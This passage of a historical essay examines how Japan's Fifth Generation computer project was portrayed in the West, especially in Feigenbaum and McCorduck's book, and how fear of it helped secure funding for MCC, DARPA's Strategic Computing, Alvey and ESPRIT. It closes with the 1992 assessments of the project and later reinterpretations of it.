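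The abilities Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe come almost word for word from the Japanese planners, whose documents express the same hopes. The phrase "the exclusive province of human reason" is their own, but it hardly exaggerates the planners' report, which had promised intelligence approaching a human being's. They also quoted the planners at length on translation, intelligent robots and the storing of mankind's knowledge.

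Feigenbaum and McCorduck changed the planners' meaning more when they wrote about trade. The planners did expect the project to strengthen Japan's position, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted the remark about bargaining power. But in the same passage the planners spoke of Japan's duty, as an economic power, to invest in leading technologies. Feigenbaum and McCorduck concluded that the Japanese saw a way to gain "leverage over all kinds of industries", called the project "an exquisite piece of economic strategy", and wrote that Japan's "survival as a nation" depended on it. The comparison with Ford had some basis, since Fuchi expected the main effect to be on personal computers, but ICOT's job was to build a prototype.

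The missing targets would have shown readers how limited some of the goals were. A translation system that left a tenth of the work to people sounds far less impressive than a machine that can converse. The extract also doesn't mention logic programming or parallel processors, the two things ICOT was working on. The full book covered both, and Weizenbaum described them in his review.

Fuchi complained that some of the applications in the book were unrealistic within ten years. This is only partly a criticism of Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who had taken the applications from the planners. But they did write that intelligent machines were to make Japan a better and richer society "by the 1990s", when the project would only just be finishing its prototype.

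They also overstated the project's funding. In the extract, they wrote that the Japanese government would spend about $450 million, which was close to the eventual total, and that participating companies would match or even double that sum. But the companies lent researchers and gave no money. Feigenbaum still remembered the project as costing about $1 billion when he spoke to Nilsson in 2007.

McCorduck wrote in her memoir that the Japanese had based their system on Feigenbaum's principle about knowledge. Weizenbaum had already complained that readers might think Japanese scientists had designed the whole programme after visiting Feigenbaum's laboratory. The planned knowledge base, with its thousands of rules, resembles an expert system. But logic programming, the machine's central idea, came from Europe. Feigenbaum told Nilsson that the Japanese chose Prolog partly to avoid imitating the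 Americans, who used Lisp.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's reporting from Tokyo is more cautious than their conclusions. When they visited ICOT in August 1982, they found forty researchers at long tables, with a couple of Apple II computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a machine elsewhere. They wrote that it did not look like a likely place for a revolution. Some of the companies had sent staff only under pressure from MITI and expected an international embarrassment. Researchers from these companies caused enough trouble that colleagues asked Fuchi to deal with it. McCorduck later recalled hearing at Hitachi that MITI had "made them do it", while NEC was determined to make the project succeed. She had found the enterprise "terribly fragile". These accounts are hard to reconcile with the book's picture of a nation carrying out a single plan.

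McCarthy also thought the project was smaller than the alarm about it suggested. It had 40 people, and he called it "a tiny part of the total Japanese computer effort". He had little doubt that ICOT would build its parallel logic machines, because he considered that straightforward engineering. But he thought Japan could finish the machines on time and still be nowhere near human-like intelligence.

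### An American lead without a plan

Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the United States was still ahead. *The great race*, an August 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, gives their estimate of the lead as two to three years and quotes their warning that Americans were "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". The authors admitted that the Japanese had little experience in software innovation or in building expert systems, but complained that Americans disliked group projects, distrusted government involvement in industry and knew little about other countries' plans.

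The United States had no single programme like Japan's, but it was already spending heavily on computer research. Weizenbaum put the Defense Department's past spending through its research agency, DARPA, at about $500 million, more than the figure Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave for the Japanese government's plan. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American money was spread over many years and many subjects.

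The charge of indifference also needed some correction. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had criticised IBM, then the leading American computer company, for its hostility to AI. In April 1983 Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told McCorduck that the company had no such policy and was doing excellent work on robotics and speech recognition. She visited its main laboratory and revised the paperback. Gomory did, however, tell her that the competition with Japan was a life-and-death struggle.

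In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. He was blunter in his private notes for the review, where he wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death," and observed that journalists like to hold readers' attention by threatening them with death.

The book gave Weizenbaum some grounds for his criticism. He quoted a passage in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned of "the wimpish end, of the American century" and foresaw America reduced to a farming country. But they also wrote that they had "resisted calling this a crisis", and they ended by urging the United States to treat Japan's challenge as an opportunity and to join the Japanese and others in developing the technology. If several countries could benefit from reasoning machines at once, the case for an American programme would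 rest on the value of the research, and finishing first would matter much less.

### A national effort

According to *The Christian Science Monitor*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck listed five options: do nothing and muddle through, form industrial consortia, set up a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or found a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly preferred the laboratory.

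Weizenbaum wrote that Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted a project on the scale of the Moon landings. McCarthy praised them as "properly cautious" about what kind of project would work. The two descriptions are compatible, since a country can spend as much as it spent on Apollo without organising the work in the same way. McCarthy explained that Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan from the start and could cut everything that did not serve it, but that such cuts would be disastrous in AI because nobody knew which research would turn out to matter.

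He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money. He warned that a single government plan might go to the group with the best political skills. He recalled that officials had refused in 1960 to support the approach that later produced modern integrated circuits. Feigenbaum had long believed that AI needed to grow. He told Nilsson that a handful of people had done nearly all the research until the mid-1970s, and that the field would never reach its grand goals in such a "piecemeal fashion". DENDRAL had persuaded him that the main ideas were already in place, in which case a large laboratory could develop them. McCarthy thought the decisive ideas were still missing, and if so, a laboratory built around the existing ones might spend its money on the wrong work.

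The book also had a six-page chapter on defence. As Weizenbaum summarised it, the authors gave five reasons for the Pentagon to pay:

- Computers would take over the management of electronic warfare, which had recently helped Israel shoot down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own.
- The United States could not let the technology pass to Japan, which was casual about secrecy.
- Precise weapons would save money because armies would need fewer of them.
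- The Defense Department had to have the newest technology.
- It also had to be able to shape that technology to its needs.

Weizenbaum thought the last reason came closest to the book's real subject. He noted that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had promised "other compelling reasons" for an American project and said they gave none in the next forty pages. That is a little unfair, because he had already set aside their main economic reason, the loss of markets to Japan. His moral objection does not depend on this criticism. He wanted students entering AI laboratories to understand that most of their future employers would be working on weapons.

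### How reviewers passed the story on

Some newspaper reviewers made the story simpler and more alarming. Schlossstein (1983) began his *Dallas Morning News* review, *Fifth Generation*, with the Meiji-era slogan "Rich Country, Strong Army" and a list of Japan's conquests up to 1940. He then wrote that Japan already "leads the way" in AI, although Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said that the United States was ahead. He repeated their argument about defence and complained that their chapter on industrial policy was too short.

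*The Christian Science Monitor* was more accurate about the American lead but presented the whole subject as a race. Its reviewer wrote that, if the project stayed on schedule, 40 Japanese researchers would introduce machines "capable of intelligent reasoning" within ten years. The computer magazine COMPUTE! (1983) called the book "a call to arms" and denied that it was a "scare" book meant to justify trade barriers.

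The book reached Britain and New Zealand with an endorsement from the British computer maker Clive Sinclair, who called the Japanese project the greatest battleground of the century and wrote, "If we lose, we are out of the game." Birss quoted him in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, an article in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in May 1984. Birss recognised the book as a polemic but accepted much of its case, and wrote that New Zealand's handful of AI experts had worked for years without official help.

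## How the Japanese project was used to win Western research money

Between 1982 and 1984, American companies, the US Defense Department, the British government and the European Community each decided on a large programme of computer research. Supporters of at least three of these programmes cited Japan in arguing for them. Alarm about the Fifth Generation project helped to raise money, most clearly in the US Congress, but the companies and officials involved also had other reasons to act. Much of the alarm dated from the October 1981 conference in Tokyo, well before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book.

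### Garvey's argument

Colin Garvey, who studies the history of AI, argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that researchers portrayed Japan as a threat because funders no longer believed their promises. He begins with the forecasts that Simon and Newell made in the late 1950s, which helped persuade the American defence research agency, later called DARPA, to pay for AI. The promised machines did not appear, and by the early 1970s the agency was cutting its support. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec recalled that his colleagues felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more.

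After that, according to Garvey, promises of intelligent machines did little to persuade officials, but warnings that Japan would build them could still work. Garvey calls this threat empty because the Japanese project was basic research with no plans for commercial products. Garvey returned to the subject a year later in the *Pacific Historical Review*.

Garvey is right that ICOT's job was to build a prototype. But the planners had also hoped to strengthen Japan's position in trade, and eight manufacturers had lent staff who would take what they learned back to their companies. Foreign competitors therefore had some reason to worry, even though there was no product.

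Part of the worry was about a different project, an eight-year programme MITI had started in January 1982 to build a supercomputer for scientific calculation. Its target was 10 billion arithmetic operations a second, and it directly challenged American makers such as Cray. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, complained that much of the press had lumped the two projects together.

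### Four programmes

| Programme | Early steps | Decision | Money | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (US companies) | Meeting in early 1982 | January 1983 | About $300 million over eight years | Not one of its four main subjects |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | Proposal in autumn 1981 | December 1983 | About $600 million planned for five years | One of three basic technologies |
| Alvey (Britain) | Workshop in January 1982 | 1983 | £350 million over five years | One of four technologies |
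| ESPRIT (European Community) | Summit support in June 1983 | February 1984 | About £850 million over five years | Mainly within one of five areas |

Each total includes money for work on chips, software or computer design as well as AI, so it does not show how much the programme spent on AI alone. Two of the programmes were also much larger than the Japanese project they were supposed to counter, which cost MITI at most about $417 million over eleven years.

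The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research company that its members jointly funded. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the DARPA programme, traces it partly to Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Dertouzos said that when he learned of the Japanese plan, "I got on the horn and started screaming." He wrote to the heads of American computer companies. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, brought eighteen industry leaders together in Orlando, and MCC opened in September 1983.

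Dertouzos's warnings are a likelier cause of MCC than the book, which publishers were bidding for at about the time of the Orlando meeting. Garvey, however, describes MCC as a response that came within months of the book. IEEE Spectrum, which Garvey quotes, called MCC the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project. But the companies faced wider competition from Japan, whose manufacturers were already winning the market for memory chips with the help of joint research. In the same year, forty American firms set up a separate body to fund university research on semiconductors.

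MCC's four programmes fit this wider problem. They covered computer-aided design and manufacture, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. The founders had not built the company around AI, though in 1984 Douglas Lenat began an AI project there called Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

### DARPA and the Japanese "arch-enemies"

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a larger budget before anyone in Washington had heard of the Fifth Generation. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, had demanded practical results and held the office's budget flat, and AI researchers had fared badly. Kahn made a budget increase a condition of taking the job in 1979. By 1982 the office's budget, which covered all kinds of computer research, had recovered to $82 million. Kahn believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were each close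 to a major advance.

This history weakens one part of Garvey's argument. Funding for computing was already recovering when the Japanese announced their project, and Kahn had made his name in computer networks, so he was hardly trying to restore his own field's credibility. But he had close ties to the AI laboratories. Allen Newell said of Kahn's office, known as IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

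Kahn took his idea to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese were announcing their plans. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the next version, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main danger.

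DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, published in October 1983, did not mention Japan in its executive summary, and its opening chapters were about the battlefield. One example was a radar that was supposed to track enemy aircraft automatically. When four planes appeared together and then split up in four directions, the radar wavered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Programmers needed several days to correct it. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises, and it planned to test them in a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

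DARPA's ambitions for AI were as high as any in the Japanese launch documents. It wrote that the new computers would have "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning". It asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third. Just over half of this would go to basic technology, a category that covered AI, computer architecture and microelectronics.

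Japan mattered much more in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He recommended a sum substantially higher than the initial $50 million. Feigenbaum testified to a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and compared DARPA to MITI.

Cooper encouraged this alarm without sharing it. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. He had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument, and he and Kahn both came home believing that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did more than anything else to sell the programme to Congress, although it was the one Kahn and Cooper believed least. President Reagan signed the bill that funded the programme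 on 8 December 1983.

Cooper's admission is the best evidence for Garvey's thesis, but Cooper was a defence official with an engineering background who wanted military applications and stronger links with industry. Reagan was increasing military spending rapidly, and Cooper had friends in the administration who shared his enthusiasm for new technology. Without the Japanese project, DARPA would probably still have expanded its computing programme, though perhaps by less and with a harder fight in Congress.

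### Britain and the European Community

British officials openly linked their programme to Japan's. The programme took its name from John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, explained that the government set up the committee in response to the Japanese programme and that the committee reported in October 1982. Officials, academics and businesspeople from Britain had attended the Tokyo conference and looked into working with the Japanese, but decided that Britain would do better to imitate them. Keliher's thesis on how the decisions were made dates a workshop on a possible British programme to January 1982.

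Feigenbaum and McCorduck cannot have started this process, because their book did not yet exist. The British edition that Birss reviewed came out in 1984, when the Alvey Programme was already running. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) reported that the government provided £200 million and industry £150 million. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*, the money covered dense chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the human-computer interface, and the government gradually reduced it from 1988.

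Britain also had its own reason to act, because its computer industry was weak. ICL, the leading British manufacturer, was negotiating with Fujitsu to secure its survival, so Japan was a possible rescuer as well as a rival. A programme for chips and software would have appealed to British ministers even if ICOT had never opened.

The evidence of Japanese influence is thinnest for the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technologies (ESPRIT). Garvey writes that the size of the DARPA budget inspired this larger European programme, but the dates do not support that. The British minister Kenneth Baker recalled that European leaders at the Stuttgart summit had called ESPRIT an exemplary project (Hansard, 1984). The summit took place in June 1983, four months before DARPA published its plan. In December, ministers agreed on how to manage the programme but not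 yet on how to finance it (Hansard, 1983). The Council adopted the first phase on 28 February 1984.

Baker supported the programme because it could help European industry "compete effectively", and Garvey quotes no European official who named the Japanese project. The programme's rules also reflect a European problem. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* explains that the Community normally paid half the cost of a project, and that each project needed at least two independent companies from different member states. The requirement for companies from different states would bring together firms that were used to working within their own borders, and it had no special connection with intelligent machines.

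### What the book can have caused

By the time Feigenbaum's book came out in 1983, Kahn had written his first proposal, Alvey's committee had reported and American companies had agreed to form MCC. Computer scientists had been discussing the project for more than a year, and Warren had already written about the reactions to it in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982). In August 1982 the president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, published a letter about the Japanese "challenge" in a tone Garvey calls hysteric. Feigenbaum had contributed to this early alarm through his lectures, before his book appeared.

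The book's clearest effect was on the vote for Strategic Computing. Feigenbaum claimed that it had "a huge influence" in winning over congressional staff. He was judging his own influence, but Roland and Shiman also attribute much of the consternation in Congress to the book. The computer scientists they describe were less impressed and derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little".

Fear was only part of the project's effect in the West. Gaines wrote that its announcement gave AI research a status it had not yet had there. Japan had succeeded with cars and semiconductors, so its choice of AI made the subject look respectable, and Western researchers could cite that choice in support of their own work. This explanation does not require anyone to have exaggerated the threat, since a British official could have copied Japan's plan simply because it seemed sensible.

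Some of the project's influence abroad was technical or administrative. Overbeek wrote in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that ICOT's commitment to logic programming had prompted sizable research projects in the United States, Europe and Korea. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. Before the project, he wrote, European companies and universities had hardly worked together, even within one country. The Alvey and ESPRIT programmes paid them to collaborate.

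### The verdicts of 1992

The portrayal of the project as a bid for thinking machines had helped to raise money in the West, but it later made the project look like a failure. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's "bold 10-year effort" to take the lead in computing was "fizzling to a close". Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, and one of its sections is headed "Machines That Would Think". The newspaper wrote that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japanese industry wanted. It also described the fear the project had spread in America, and named MCC and the Defense Department's programme as responses. Fuchi said that critics who had once thought him reckless now blamed him because he had "failed to achieve such grand goals".

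The foreign researchers whose evaluations ICOT collected that year were kinder, though they were ICOT's guests and some had worked with it. Neither Stevens nor Overbeek judged ICOT by whether it had built a thinking machine. Stevens, who had helped install ICOT's workstations at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, wrote in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that people found the project hard to judge because they could not agree whether it was basic research or advanced development. Overbeek listed advances in logic programming, software for parallel computers and applications.

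Critics are right that ICOT produced no human-like intelligence. That is a fair criticism of the planning committee, which had written of intelligence approaching a person's, and partly of Fuchi, who belonged to the committee. But it has little force against the aims he described as director, which centred on redesigning the computer around logic, and ICOT had no schedule for achieving human-like intelligence.

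DARPA's Strategic Computing programme failed by the same standard. Roland and Shiman write that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and that its managers dropped that goal in favour of "high performance computing". Garvey complains that nobody held the Western programmes to account as they did the Japanese one. This overstates a real difference, since Roland and Shiman's book did hold Strategic Computing to account. One participant at a 1985 conference already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

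ICOT also had no commercial success. Its applications remained demonstrations, and it gave its software away. If the project was basic research, as Garvey maintains, commercial success is a poor test of it, and the Times itself reported that executives valued the hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers it had trained. But Fuchi had expected the work to change personal computers, and his colleagues had expected inference machines to replace general-purpose ones, neither of which happened. The commercial failure therefore counts against their longer-term hopes, but not against the narrower task of building a prototype.

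The criticism of ICOT's technical choices is the most damaging, because it concerns what Fuchi himself set out to do. According to the Times, the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but ended up at odds with the industry's direction. This criticism is hard to dispute on hardware, because ordinary workstations soon overtook ICOT's special processors, much as Mark Stickel, one of the evaluators, had warned.

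The choice of language is easier to defend. With KL1, Fuchi largely showed that logic could connect knowledge processing with parallel hardware. He had also wanted logic to become the basis of a new generation of computers, but the industry did not adopt it.

### Later retellings

Later accounts judge the project less harshly but disagree about its purpose. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls it ahead of its time but a commercial failure, and credits it with advances in concurrent logic programming. KubeDojo's online history is titled "The Japanese Threat", even though it reports Fuchi's complaint that the project's image was exaggerated. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue argues that American visitors looked for the goals of American AI research, did not find them, and so failed to see that the Japanese had different ones.

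Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, presents the episode as a forerunner of today's rivalry between the United States and China. "Arms race" is a reasonable name for how Cooper sold his programme to Congress, but it fits ICOT less well, since ICOT invited foreign researchers to Tokyo and let anyone copy its software.
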